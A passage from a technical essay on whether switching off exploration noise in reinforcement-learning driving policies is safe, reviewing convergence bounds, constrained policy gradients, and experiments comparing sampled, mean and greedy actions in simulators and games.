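With γ = 0.99, the first term is 10,000 L_p R. If a steering change of 1° multiplies the probability of any next state by at most e, or about 2.7, then L_p = 1 per degree. For steering noise of 0.3°, the bound on the gap is therefore at least 3,000R. Every return in this task lies between −100R and 100R, so the returns of two policies can differ by at most 200R, and the bound is informative only if σ is below about 0.02°. The true gap may be far smaller than the bound, but an engineer would have to measure it.

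### Less noise, more runs

The bound suggests training with as little noise as possible. The difficulty is that the algorithm learns from the noise. For normally distributed action noise, the basic estimate of the gradient in a one-step task is

return × (ε / σ²) × ∇_θ μ_θ(s)

The policy thus shifts towards actions whose random deviation improved the return. If the return is c + gε, the average of return × ε/σ² is g, the correct slope, but its standard deviation is roughly c/σ when c is large compared with gσ. Dividing σ by ten then makes the standard deviation of each estimate ten times as large, so the algorithm needs a hundred times as many runs for the same accuracy.

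Montenegro and colleagues turn this into a bound on the number of training runs. They need a further assumption, weak gradient domination:

J* − J(θ) ≤ α ‖∇J(θ)‖ + β

Here J* is the best achievable return, and α and β are constants. Wherever the gradient is zero, the return is within β of the best, so training cannot get stuck on a much worse policy.

For a fixed noise level, the number of runs needed to come within a tolerated error ε of the target grows as 1/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes eight times as many runs. The deployed policy can still fall short of the best deterministic one by ε + β + 3Lσ√d, and further training does not reduce the last term. To remove it, σ has to shrink along with ε. The number of runs then grows as 1/ε⁷, and halving the error takes 128 times as many. If the slopes of the reward and of the transition probabilities also change gradually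 with the action, the number grows as 1/ε⁵, and halving the error takes 32 times as many. Montenegro and colleagues present these figures as proof that convergence to the best deterministic policy is possible, and caution against using them to set σ.

The choice between action noise and parameter noise involves a similar trade-off. Under the additional smoothness conditions, the bound on the number of runs with shrinking noise grows with the square of the number of action components for action noise, and with the square of the number of parameters for parameter noise. This favours action noise, because a driving policy has two or three action components but may have many thousands of parameters. Long runs favour parameter noise, because the computer draws it only once per run. Doubling the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) multiplies the bound by about 1,000 for action noise and about 500 for parameter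 noise.

### The noise level in experiments

To test the trade-off, Montenegro and colleagues trained policies for three bodies in the MuJoCo physics simulator: a swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah. They used two algorithms, GPOMDP, which added noise to the actions, and PGPE, which added it to the parameters. Each training session had 2,000 updates, with 100 runs per update, and was repeated five times for each noise variance from 0.01 to 100. All the policies were linear, with 16 to 102 parameters.

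The gap between the noisy return and the return with the noise off grew with the variance, but the best deployed policies came from intermediate variances. With action noise, the best variance was 1 for the swimmer and 10 for the other two bodies. With parameter noise, it was 10 for the swimmer and 1 for the others.

An action-noise variance of 10 is large in these tasks, where motor commands run from −1 to 1 and the simulator clips anything outside that range. If the mean command is near zero, about three quarters of the sampled commands fall outside the limits. Policies trained with this much noise still gave the best results once the noise was turned off. The best noise level depends heavily on the task. In a small linear-quadratic problem, the best variances among those tested were 0.0001 for action noise and 0.001 for parameter noise.

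The two kinds of noise compared roughly as the theory predicts. Action noise gave better deployed policies for the hopper and HalfCheetah, whose policies have more parameters, and parameter noise did better for the swimmer, whose runs were twice as long. When a neural network of 1,344 parameters replaced the swimmer's linear policy, parameter noise produced worse deployed policies at both run lengths tested. Action noise worked well in runs of 100 steps but did much worse than with the linear policy in runs of 200. The networks started from random parameters and the linear policies from zero, so the number of parameters may not explain the whole difference.

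None of these tasks includes traffic or a limit on harm. They show that a policy trained with heavy noise can perform well without it, but a higher average return for a swimmer is weak evidence about a car's rare crashes.

### Adding limits on harm or cost

Montenegro and colleagues extended the analysis in 2025 to problems with constraints, using an algorithm called C-PG. It minimises an expected cost J₀, which is the negative of the return, while keeping other expected costs Jᵢ below limits bᵢ. For a car, one of these might be the expected number of hard-braking events per trip. The algorithm works with the function

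J₀(θ) + Σ λᵢ (Jᵢ(θ) − bᵢ) − (ω/2) ‖λ‖²

Each λᵢ sets the penalty for exceeding limit i. C-PG alternates between changing the policy to lower this function and changing the λᵢ values to raise it, so λᵢ increases while the policy exceeds limit i. The last term, with its small constant ω, keeps the λᵢ values from growing without bound and makes the process more stable.

That term also introduces a bias. With one constraint, the Lagrange multiplier that maximises the function is (J₁ − b₁)/ω when the policy exceeds the limit and zero otherwise. If keeping J₁ down requires a multiplier of 3 and ω is 0.01, the policy settles 0.03 above its limit. An engineer can compensate by setting the limit 0.03 lower, and Montenegro and colleagues propose a correction of this kind.

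Switching off the noise changes the function above by at most (1 + Σλᵢ) L σ √d, which is the earlier bound multiplied by 1 + Σλᵢ. A constraint that is hard to satisfy has a large multiplier λᵢ, so the guarantee is weakest for the constraints that most restrict the policy.

If ω and σ both shrink in proportion to the tolerated error ε, the number of runs grows as 1/ε⁸, or as 1/ε⁶ under a stronger gradient condition. The deployed deterministic policy is then guaranteed an error of at most order ε plus a constant. Part of the constant comes from the weak form of gradient domination, as before, and part comes from the noise. The noise part arises because the bound multiplies σ by the largest Lagrange multiplier that C-PG allows, which grows as 1/ω, so the product stays the same when ω and σ shrink together. Letting σ shrink as ε² would remove the noise part, but by the same formula the number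 of runs would grow as 1/ε¹⁰ under the weaker gradient condition.

The guarantee also covers only expected costs, not the cost of each trip.

In the experiments, C-PG usually needed fewer runs than its competitors. On a grid world with walls, it reached the goal of the constrained problem in fewer runs than NPG-PD and RPG-PD, two established methods that spend additional runs estimating the value of every state and action. It also needed fewer runs than versions of these methods on a two-dimensional linear-quadratic problem with a limit on control cost. Turning off the action noise in that problem markedly lowered the cost, as the linear-quadratic calculation predicts, because random commands add to a cost on commands. The resulting deterministic policies consistently respected the limit.

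Another experiment trained policies for the swimmer and the hopper with a limit on the energy used in movement, at noise variances from 0.01 to 1. The difference in energy use between the noisy and noise-free policies grew with the noise, but the difference in return grew consistently only with action noise. As in the unconstrained experiments, training with an intermediate noise level gave the best deterministic policy that stayed within the limit.

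### Learning without action noise

D-PGPD, the method of Rozada and colleagues, never trains a stochastic policy. At each update, it replaces the action in every state s with the action a that maximises

A(s, a) − ‖a − π(s)‖² / (2η)

where π(s) is the current action and A(s, a) measures how much better a is. A includes the price of the constraint and a small penalty on large actions. The subtracted term keeps the new action close to the old one, and a smaller η means smaller steps. Since the trained policy and the deployed policy are the same, switching off the noise causes no gap at all.

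Learning still requires information about other actions. Montenegro and colleagues object that exploration depends on a random environment, but this applies only partly to the version that learns from samples. Rozada and colleagues assume a simulator and a preselected distribution of states and actions. The algorithm draws a state and a first action from this distribution, then follows the deterministic policy to estimate the return. Their proof requires the distribution to cover all possible actions in the states that the best policy visits. Exploration therefore comes from the choice of starting states and actions. A simulated car can start half a metre off centre with its wheels turned 2° the wrong way, but a real car on a road cannot jump to such a situation at will.

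The algorithm needs a very large number of sampled runs, which Montenegro and colleagues report as of order ε⁻¹⁸. The derivation by Rozada and colleagues explains the exponent. The algorithm needs about 1/ε⁶ updates with a step size η of order ε⁴. The sampling error in each update is proportional to 1/(η²N), where N is the number of runs sampled per update, and it must not exceed order ε⁴. N therefore has to grow as 1/ε¹², which gives 1/ε¹⁸ runs in total. Halving the error multiplies this bound by 262,144, compared with 256 for C-PG's bound of 1/ε⁸. The two bounds are upper limits proved under different assumptions, so they do not predict how the methods compare on a given task.

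Rozada and colleagues also assume that the value of an action, minus a penalty for large actions, is concave, so it has a single peak in each state. This holds for a vehicle with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, but generally not for a car that can pass an obstacle on either side. A strong enough penalty would remove the dip in value between the car's two good actions, but it would also move the solution away from the best policy.

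In a simulated navigation task with a speed limit, D-PGPD converged over 40,000 updates to a policy that satisfied the limit, while the competing method PGDual oscillated and violated it. Montenegro and colleagues later added C-PG to the same task and found that it converged faster and satisfied the limit better, and that D-PGPD and PGDual both showed considerable variance and instability. C-PG's noise-free policies violated the limit less than its noisy ones. The comparison between methods is not entirely even, however, because C-PG trained on runs of 100 steps without discounting, and the other two trained on runs of 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99.

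### Assumptions that driving breaks

These proofs assume several conditions that do not hold for the controllers and roads in the safety argument, but not all of these conditions are needed for the same result.

The convergence proofs for action noise assume that a small change in the parameters changes the action by at most a fixed multiple of that change, whatever the parameter values. Even a tiny network that multiplies its input x by w₁ and then by w₂ violates this assumption, because a change in w₁ changes the output by w₂x times as much, and w₂ has no upper limit unless the designer imposes one. Gradient domination is also hard to establish for a large driving network. Without these conditions, training may end on a poor policy. The bound on the gap for action noise still holds, because it depends on how the vehicle and the reward respond to actions, not on how the network produces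 them.

A tiny difference in steering angle may determine whether a car clears a barrier by a centimetre or scrapes it and incurs a huge penalty. If the reward includes that penalty immediately, it jumps at the point of contact, and no finite L_r exists. If the simulator instead records the crash in the next state, the probability of that state can jump from 0 to 1, and the change in its logarithm is unbounded. Montenegro and colleagues do not analyse collisions, but their smoothness conditions exclude such jumps. When a policy steers the car exactly along the boundary between passing and crashing, arbitrarily small noise can change the return by a large part of the collision penalty.

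Outside disturbances can restore smoothness, at least for the average return. Suppose that a collision costs 100 points and gusts shift the car sideways by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. The expected penalty then changes by at most about 200 points per metre of planned clearance, or about 2,000 if the standard deviation is 0.02 m. The gap bound applies again, but it weakens as the gusts get smaller. It also cannot show whether removing the action noise helps. Removing it prevents collisions if the mean action keeps the car just clear of the barrier, but causes a collision on every run if the mean action leads into the barrier and only the random deviations sometimes miss it.

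The proofs assume that actions have no limits, and Montenegro and colleagues handle real limits by treating the clipping of out-of-range actions as part of the environment. Clipping makes the average executed action differ from the mean action. If the network outputs full left steering, noise to the left has no effect and noise to the right reduces the turn. With the noise off, the car therefore turns more sharply than it did on average in training.

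PPO implementations commonly learn the noise level σ along with the other parameters, and SAC usually learns a separate noise level for each state. The bound on the number of runs needed to converge grows with a smoothness constant that can be proportional to 1/σ². If training can drive σ towards zero, that constant has no upper limit and the guarantee no longer holds. Montenegro and colleagues therefore exclude learned noise. They also exclude methods that reward entropy, mostly because these methods maximise a substitute objective that is even further from the performance of the best deterministic policy.

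The gap bound holds for whatever noise level a policy has when training ends. The same proof works when the noise level varies with the state, if σ stands for its largest value. An engineer can therefore check a trained controller's final noise level in each state. If it is close to zero everywhere, there is little noise to remove. If it is high in some states, for example at a junction, the deployed policy may behave differently there from the policy that training evaluated.

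## What happened when trained policies had their noise removed

The theoretical bound does not determine whether removing the noise raises or lowers a policy's return. A direct test is to freeze a trained policy and run it on the same task with and without noise. In such tests, some policies perform about the same without noise, some improve a little, and some stop working.

### One racing policy, run both ways

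An early test of this kind, *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2021), trained PPO policies on two simulated tasks. The first was CarRacing, where the policy receives overhead images of a car on a random track with 12 curves. It returns a steering value and a single throttle value, from full braking at −1 to full throttle at 1. The track consists of 250 to 350 tiles. The car earns 1,000 points for visiting all of them, loses 0.1 points per frame, and loses 100 points if it strays too far from the track, which also ends the run. Runs are limited to 1,000 frames, so a run can score above 900 only if the car visits every tile.

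Petrazzini and Antonelo trained five policies that sample actions from a normal distribution and five that sample from a Beta distribution, which is bounded. They ran each policy for 100 episodes with sampled actions and 100 with the mean action.

The normal policies averaged 890.5 points with random draws and 370.4 with the mean action. A car that scores 370 points in a run that uses all 1,000 frames has visited about 47% of the tiles. The Beta policies lost less. With random draws, each of the five averaged more than 900 points and passed 900 in at least 60% of its runs. With the mean action, their average fell to 816.1, and only 26% of the runs passed 900.

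Removing the noise made little difference in the second task, LunarLander, where the policy must land a spacecraft gently by controlling two engines. Using the mean action instead of random draws raised the average score from 219.0 to 225.7 for policies with a normal distribution and lowered it from 273.6 to 267.0 for those with a Beta distribution.

The results on the two tasks may differ because different amounts of noise remained after training. Petrazzini and Antonelo used an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, on CarRacing but not on LunarLander. At one moment just before a left turn, a significant portion of 5,000 actions sampled from a trained policy with a normal distribution fell outside the valid range for steering and throttle, so that policy was still very noisy. However, the tasks also differ in inputs, networks and length of training, and the experiment does not separate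 these causes.

The second premise of the safety argument, that the policy is otherwise as good without noise, is clearly false for the racing policies. CarRacing has no traffic, so leaving the track is its closest equivalent to a crash. Repeatable steering hardly makes a car safer if the car cannot follow the track.

### How removing noise can make a car drive worse

Petrazzini and Antonelo do not explain why the mean action did so badly. Several mechanisms could produce such a drop, but none is an established cause of these results.

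Clipping out-of-range actions can make a car drive faster when the noise is removed. Suppose that on a straight, the policy draws its throttle from a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1. About 69% of the draws exceed 1 and become full throttle, 24% give partial throttle, and 7% brake. The average executed value is about 0.80. With the noise off, the policy returns 1.5 at every step and the simulator clips it to 1.0. The car stays at full throttle, so it reaches the next curve at a higher speed than it usually did in training.

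In this example, the noise helps control the car's speed. Training rewards the policy for how the car drives with random draws, which often produce partial throttle or braking. A mean of 1.5 can work well with this noise even if constant full throttle would not. An engineer could deploy the average of the clipped draws, here 0.80, instead of the mean, and the policy would still be deterministic. Testing the racing policies this way would show how much of the lost score is due to clipping.

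Petrazzini and Antonelo discuss how clipping affects training. If the policy draws 1.5 and clipping reduces it to 1.0, the update uses the probability of drawing 1.5 but the outcome of executing 1.0. This mismatch biases the gradient, and using a Beta distribution avoids it.

At least one mechanism other than clipping must explain why the Beta policies lost more than 80 points. Their sampled actions always lie within the valid range, so in any given situation the mean action equals the average executed action.

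A mean action can also fall between two good ones, as with the car that averages passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. This requires a distribution with two peaks, and those in the CarRacing experiment have only one. Some planners, however, can represent several options.

A policy with one peak can fail in a similar way over several steps. Suppose it steers left when the car is slightly left of the obstacle's centre, right when it is slightly right, and straight ahead when it is exactly in line. With action noise, the first few draws move the car to one side, and the policy then steers further that way. Without the noise, the car depends on gusts or sensor errors to start it moving to one side, and these may be smaller than the action noise. If the offset doubles every half second, a car that starts 1 cm off centre needs about 1.7 seconds longer to clear the obstacle than one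 that starts 10 cm off, which is 33 m of road at 20 m/s.

### Sampled and greedy actions in video games

In a larger comparison, *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) tested PPO policies on eight video games from the ProcGen benchmark, which generates new levels automatically. The policies choose among 15 discrete actions, which can't be meaningfully averaged, so the noise-free version takes the most probable action. This is called greedy selection.

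Keshari trained six policies per game and ran each one both ways on levels it had not seen in training. As a baseline, he also measured random play, which chooses all 15 actions equally often. The average scores were as follows:

| Game | Random play | Sampled actions | Greedy actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| bigfish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
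| coinrun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| bossfight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In miner, the six policies scored about five times as much as random play when they sampled their actions. When they acted greedily, they scored only half as much as random play, and all six fell below it. Greedy selection also did much worse than sampling in coinrun and heist, but it did better for all six policies in fruitbot and for five of the six in bossfight. The differences in the other three games were within the experiment's random variation.

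The amount of randomness left in a policy does not predict whether it will do better with or without its noise. Keshari measured this randomness as entropy, which can be at most 2.71 for 15 actions. The starpilot policy had the lowest entropy, 1.79, and scored about the same with and without noise, as one would expect when there is less noise to remove. But the fruitbot and miner policies had almost equal entropies, 2.08 and 2.09, and removing the noise improved one and ruined the other.

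Keshari suggests that a greedy policy can get stuck. Suppose a character stands next to a wall, and the policy gives a probability of 0.4 to walking into it and 0.3 to the move that leads around it. If walking into the wall changes nothing, the greedy policy keeps walking into it forever. If the other actions change nothing either, a policy that samples its actions at random has only a 3% chance of still being there after ten steps.

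Keshari also considered an explanation specific to these games, in which several of the 15 buttons often do the same thing. If a policy splits a probability of 0.6 equally among three buttons that all move left, each has only 0.2, so the greedy policy picks a different button with a probability of 0.3. To test this, he added up the probabilities of equivalent buttons before choosing. This changed the chosen type of action on 38% of steps in miner and 73% in heist, but it did not raise the score significantly in any game. That makes the first explanation more likely, although he did not isolate it, and his grouping of the buttons may have been imperfect.

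The policies were far from fully trained. Keshari trained them for 8 million steps instead of the standard 25 million, and used an entropy bonus that kept them more random. More training might shrink the differences, but it does not always remove them. In heist, the greedy policies still scored below random play after 25 million steps, though that run also used a different training setup.

A car can get stuck in a similar way at a junction. Suppose its policy gives a probability of 0.6 to waiting and 0.4 to pulling out, and its input doesn't change. A car that always takes the most probable action waits forever, while one that samples its actions soon pulls out. Pulling out is better only if the gap in traffic is safe, and random sampling adds no information about that.

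### Mean or mode

To remove the noise from a continuous policy, engineers have to choose a single action from its distribution, usually the mean or the mode (the peak). The two are the same for a normal distribution but not for a skewed one. A Beta distribution with parameters 2 and 5, for example, has a mean of 0.29 and a mode of 0.20. If the action is throttle on a scale from 0 to 1, the mode gives 30% less throttle than the mean. With the parameters reversed, the mean is 0.71 and the mode is 0.80, so the mode gives more.

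In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) compared deterministic and stochastic driving in the simulator CARLA. They used PPO to train a Beta policy with the design of Roach, an earlier learned driver that uses the mode of its action distribution. The test had 36 routes of one to two kilometres, each with 5 to 21 dangerous situations. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for each infraction, such as a collision.

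Using the mode gave an average driving score of 33, with a standard deviation of 10 across five training runs. Using the mean gave 34, with a standard deviation of 7. Both versions used the same trained policies, which makes the comparison fairer, but the one-point difference is very small relative to the variation between runs. Cars that used the mean completed slightly less of their routes (86% against 90%) but lost less of their score to infractions. With five training runs, neither difference is strong evidence about safety.

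Jaeger and colleagues prefer the mean because PPO optimises expected performance under the action distribution. This does not quite justify the choice, because the average return over the random draws can differ greatly from the return of the average action (as with the car that steers between two good options). These two returns are equal if return changes linearly across the range of actions the policy draws. That is a reasonable approximation when the distribution is narrow, but then the mean and the mode are usually close together.

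The experiment shows that Beta policies can drive in traffic without their noise, though poorly. Because both versions are deterministic, it does not show what effect the noise had. Jaeger and colleagues later raised the driving score to 64 with a simpler reward and 30 times as much training data.

### Deterministic and stochastic drivers trained separately

Some comparisons train a deterministic policy and a stochastic one separately, so they don't test what happens when noise is removed from a trained policy. *The Effects of Entropy Regularization and Lyapunov Stability Constraint* (Madi, 2022), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, made such a comparison on a lane-keeping task. Two simulated cars drove along a straight, three-lane, 200 m road, one in each outer lane. One algorithm learned deterministic policies, and a similar one learned stochastic policies with an entropy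 bonus. A third added a stability constraint to the stochastic version. Madi trained each algorithm five times and tested every resulting policy for 500 episodes, with three levels of sensor noise.

The deterministic policies stayed closer to the lane centre and left the road least often at every level of sensor noise, as the calculations for the lane-keeping car would suggest. But they also had the highest collision rates at every level. When sensor noise was absent or moderate, the stochastic policies with the stability constraint had the highest rate of reaching their goals, but the deterministic policies did when it was highest.

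Madi suggests that a stochastic policy avoids more collisions because it has more actions to draw from when two cars are on a collision course. This is possible, but Madi does not test it in the thesis, and a random swerve can also cause a collision. Differences in training could also explain the result. The deterministic algorithm's returns varied more between its five training runs, and in some runs across the experiment, performance rose quickly and then collapsed. Madi tested the best version saved from each run, but a few badly trained policies could still have raised the average collision rate.

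The thesis therefore gives some support to deterministic policies for lane-keeping, but not for safety overall. It also does not show what would happen if the noise were removed from one of the trained stochastic policies. That policy would keep everything it had learned while driving with noise, including any behavior that helped it avoid the other car. It might steer more steadily and keep its lower collision rate, or it might lose that lower rate. Running the existing policies with their mean actions would test this without any further training.

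### Which actions produced the published collision rates

Self-play, in which a policy learns to drive in traffic made up of its own copies, has produced some of the lowest collision rates for learned drivers in simulation. The published rates are useful evidence about deployment only if the tested policy chose its actions the same way the deployed one will.

In *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the policy samples its actions at random during training, but the car always takes the most probable action in testing. The original policy had an at-fault collision rate of 3.75% on 1,000 difficult tasks from recorded traffic, each run with eight kinds of surrounding traffic. After further training with the paper's method, the rate was 2.57%. Both rates are for noise-free cars, and Wei and colleagues report no runs with sampled actions for comparison.

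In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) found that an average of 0.44% of cars collided in 10,000 traffic scenes that the policy had not seen in training. This rate is harder to interpret because they state that actions were sampled in training but not how they were chosen in the test. Whether the policy sampled its actions or always took the most probable one could matter, because it has only 13 steering settings, 30° apart. To steer 10° on average, a sampling policy could draw 0° two thirds of the time and 30° one third of the time. The greedy version would choose 0° until the car had drifted far enough to make another setting more probable, so it would follow a somewhat different path.

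In a follow-up from the same group, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) added a small amount of human driving data to self-play and tested the resulting policies among cars that replayed recorded human trajectories. With between 30 minutes and three hours of human data, the at-fault collision rate was 0.6% to 0.7%, compared with 2.1% for self-play alone. Their description of the tests again leaves it unclear whether the actions were sampled or greedy. In an additional test, they ran each policy ten times in each of 200 difficult scenes. This hints at sampled actions, because repeating a scene makes most sense if the runs can differ, but it is not conclusive.

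The gap between 2.57% and 0.44% does not show whether greedy actions are more dangerous, because the two rates come from different tasks and count different collisions. Wei and colleagues chose tasks with a lot of interaction and counted only at-fault collisions. The 2025 rate from Cornelisse and colleagues counts every collision and includes cars that start right next to their goals and barely need to move.

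Readers can't assume that researchers deliberately chose how a policy's actions were selected during testing. Keshari examined the published code of twelve earlier ProcGen projects. Eleven tested their policies on new levels, and all eleven sampled actions when testing the kind of policy that PPO trains. In nine of them, the test code didn't explicitly set the selection method and inherited sampling from elsewhere in the program. These are game projects, but a driving project could easily inherit a setting in the same way. An engineer who then deployed the greedy version would be relying on a collision rate measured on a different policy.

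The results of Wei and colleagues also give some idea of how much random draws can matter in difficult traffic. Their method restarts a failed drive from an earlier moment, tries several driving styles from cautious to aggressive, and reruns the best successful attempt with new random draws for all the cars that the policy controls. About 12% of these reruns failed because of chance, since the starting point and driving style were the same. The method selected these situations because the policy had already failed in them.

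Before the additional training, 23% of the greedy cars' test runs in the same study timed out, usually after the car had waited too long or stopped altogether. Greedy selection could contribute to this, as it may have done in Keshari's games. But indirect evidence suggests that random draws alone would not solve the problem. When Wei and colleagues allowed only retries in the original driving style, with fresh random draws, the trained policy scored 59.8, barely more than the 58.7 from ordinary further training. With all the driving styles available, it scored 66.6.

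Measuring the effect of action noise on rare collisions would take a large experiment. Suppose a policy collides in 0.6% of scenarios under one action-selection rule and 0.7% under the other. A tester would need roughly 100,000 independent scenarios for each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. With the 10,000 scenarios in the two studies by Cornelisse and colleagues, a tester would usually miss it.

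Testers could reduce that number by pairing the runs. Wei and colleagues use the same random draws across several versions of a drive, so that differences in outcome are less likely to come from chance. A tester could run each scenario twice, once with sampled and once with greedy actions, using the same random draws for the surrounding cars both times. Most scenarios would end the same way under both rules, so the tester could concentrate on the few in which only one of the two runs ended in a crash.

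## When a random choice beats every fixed one

The experiments above tested particular trained policies, some of which relied on their own noise. The safety argument's third premise, that driving never needs a random choice, is about the best policy anyone could design. This premise is provably true for a large class of problems, but it can fail when the controller lacks information, when a limit on harm applies only on average, or when other people react to what they expect the car to do.

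### Why one best action is usually enough

Suppose the controller observes everything relevant and its only goal is the highest expected return. In some state, steering left leads to an expected return of 8 and steering right to 5. A policy that steers left with probability p has an expected return of 8p + 5(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so a random choice can at best match the best single action. An engineer can replace each random choice with the best single action in every state at once without lowering the expected return, because each action then leads to states whose values have not fallen.

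Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015), in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, prove the result geometrically for problems with finitely many states and actions. They describe each policy by the share of time the system spends in each state taking each action. The average reward is a weighted sum of these shares. The possible combinations of shares form a solid with flat faces. A weighted sum always reaches its maximum at a corner of such a solid, and every corner corresponds to a deterministic policy.

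### A gap on the left or the right

Suppose that roadworks block the road except for a gap, which is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The controller's input is the same either way. If the car tries the wrong side, it stops at the barrier, backs up and receives the same input again.

A fixed policy without memory, such as "always go left", gets through on the first attempt in half the cases and never in the other half. A policy that picks a side at random succeeds on half its attempts, so it needs two on average. About one car in 32 needs more than five. A fixed policy with memory tries the left and then, if that fails, the right, so it never needs more than two attempts and averages 1.5.

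The random policy works only if it keeps one choice for the whole attempt. If it picked "left" or "right" at random twenty times a second, the commands would largely cancel and the car would head for the barrier, unless its first small movement to one side changed the input enough to determine the later choices. Without that change in input, the controller needs one bit of memory to keep its choice. It could use the same bit to store which side to try next, flipping it after a failure, and then it would not need the random draw.

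Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, proved that a random policy can outperform a fixed policy without memory by an arbitrarily large margin. Their example has two states that look identical. In each state, one action earns R and moves the system to the other state, while the other action loses R and changes nothing. The action that earns R in one state loses R in the other. A fixed policy must take the same action in both states, so it earns R at most once and then loses R at every step. Choosing between the actions with equal probability earns zero on average.

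With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the best fixed policy has a return of −8 and the random one a return of 0. Raising R widens the gap without limit. But a deterministic policy that remembers its previous action and alternates between the two actions has a return of at least 8, close to the 10 that a controller could get if it saw the true state.

The best random mix can be unequal. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024) gives an example with three states that all look the same. One action gives a reward of −0.5 in every state, and the other gives −1, 0 or 2, depending on the state. The best policy without memory takes the first action with a probability of about 0.39. PPO could learn this mix, but an entropy bonus would pull the probability towards 0.5.

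In another example from the same paper, random choices barely help. The system moves along numbered positions, and the controller observes only whether the current number is odd or even. One action is correct at positions 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, and the other is correct everywhere else. A mistake sends the system back to position 1. A controller that could observe the position itself would have a return of 10. The best fixed policy without memory has a return of 4.02, and Sinha and colleagues found a negligible difference when they searched over random policies. Fixed policies that follow a repeating schedule did much better, with returns of 7.48 for a three-step schedule and 9.61 for a nine-step one. A longer schedule isn't always better, since the best four-step schedule reached only 6.18.

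### Memory and caution as alternatives

In all these examples, the controller can act on a belief instead of on its latest input alone. A belief is a probability for each possible state of the world, given everything the controller has observed and done. At the roadworks, the belief starts at 50% for each side and moves to 100% for the right after a failed attempt on the left. The belief contains all the relevant information the controller has, so the theorem for fully observed problems applies again, and some deterministic policy that acts on the belief is as good as any random one.

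Calculating an exact belief requires a model of the world and the sensors, which a learned controller usually lacks. Designers often instead give the network several recent camera frames or a recurrent memory that it updates at each step. Sinha and colleagues point out that neither generally captures everything relevant. They illustrate this with a corridor in which a sign at the entrance shows which way to turn at the far end. A controller that stores a fixed number of recent inputs fails if the corridor is longer than its memory. At 20 frames per second, a road sign that a car passed thirty seconds ago is 600 frames back.

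Random policies without memory need fewer computing resources to run, but the best one can be hard to find. According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Littman proved that finding the optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size.

Montúfar and colleagues showed that a policy without memory needs randomness, if at all, only for ambiguous inputs, those that more than one situation can produce. In one of their examples, a maze has two cells that look alike but require moves in opposite directions. Every deterministic policy without memory loops forever in this maze. Only two of the maze's ten possible inputs are ambiguous, so a policy can respond to the other eight deterministically.

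On a road, almost every camera image is ambiguous in this strict sense, because a pedestrian could be standing behind any parked van. But ambiguity calls for a random choice only if no single action works well enough in all the possible situations. Another of their examples has two states that look alike, where the right action in one is disastrous in the other and a third action is moderately bad in both. Suppose the two states are equally likely, a correct guess gains 10 points and a wrong one loses 100. Any random mix of the two guesses then loses 45 points on average, while the cautious third action might lose only 5. Slowing down beside the van is a similarly cautious action, and a deterministic policy can take it every time.

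### Unfamiliar roads

Even if its sensors miss nothing, a controller can lack information because it trained on too few situations. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue that unfamiliar environments create the same problem as the identical-looking roadworks. Several versions of the world fit the training data, and the controller lacks the information to identify which one it is in.

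Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated this with a guessing game. A program gets a picture of a piece of clothing and has to name its category. It loses one point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing at the same picture until it is right or has used 20 guesses. A policy trained with a standard method on 10,000 pictures learned to give one fixed answer per picture. When its first answer to a new picture was wrong, it repeated that answer until it ran out of guesses. Ghosh and colleagues also tested a version that guessed at random after the first mistake and a version that worked through the categories from most to least likely. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but the fixed policy did worse than the other two on new ones.

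For this game, they derived the best policy without memory, which chooses each answer with a probability proportional to the square root of the chance that the answer is right. If the gap at the roadworks were on the left in 80% of cases, the car would go left two thirds of the time and need 1.8 attempts on average. Matching the odds by going left 80% of the time would take 2 attempts on average, the same as tossing a fair coin. A car with memory that tried the left first would need 1.2.

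Their argument is one possible explanation for why some greedy policies in Keshari's video games scored below random play on new levels. But it gives little support to action noise in itself. Ghosh and colleagues proved that general-purpose randomness, such as that produced by an entropy bonus, can also do arbitrarily badly, because its amount does not depend on the controller's uncertainty. A good maze solver might act deterministically in mazes like those it trained on and explore at random only in unfamiliar ones.

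Their method trains four policies on overlapping sets of levels and penalises each for differing from a combination of all four. It outperformed PPO on new levels in three of four ProcGen games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training levels in the maze game, PPO's score on new levels fell below that of the untrained policy it started from, while the new method avoided this decline. These comparisons show that accounting for uncertainty helps, but they do not test random actions against fixed ones.

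One of their proofs shows how a coin toss can beat a policy that is optimal in almost every possible world. Suppose a manoeuvre earns 1 in 99% of worlds and loses 200 in the rest, while doing nothing earns 0. Always performing the manoeuvre is the best policy in 99% of worlds, but across all of them it loses an average of 1.01 per step. Tossing a coin to decide loses half as much, because it performs the manoeuvre half as often. Never performing it loses nothing, so the best policy here is still a fixed one. A car faces a similar choice on an unfamiliar road where overtaking may not be safe.

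Mistakes in the guessing game also do little harm. A car that has stopped in front of traffic cones can safely try one side and then the other. At 90 km/h, a wrong attempt may end in a crash before the car can try again, so neither random retries nor a memory of failed ones would help.

### Limits that hold only on average

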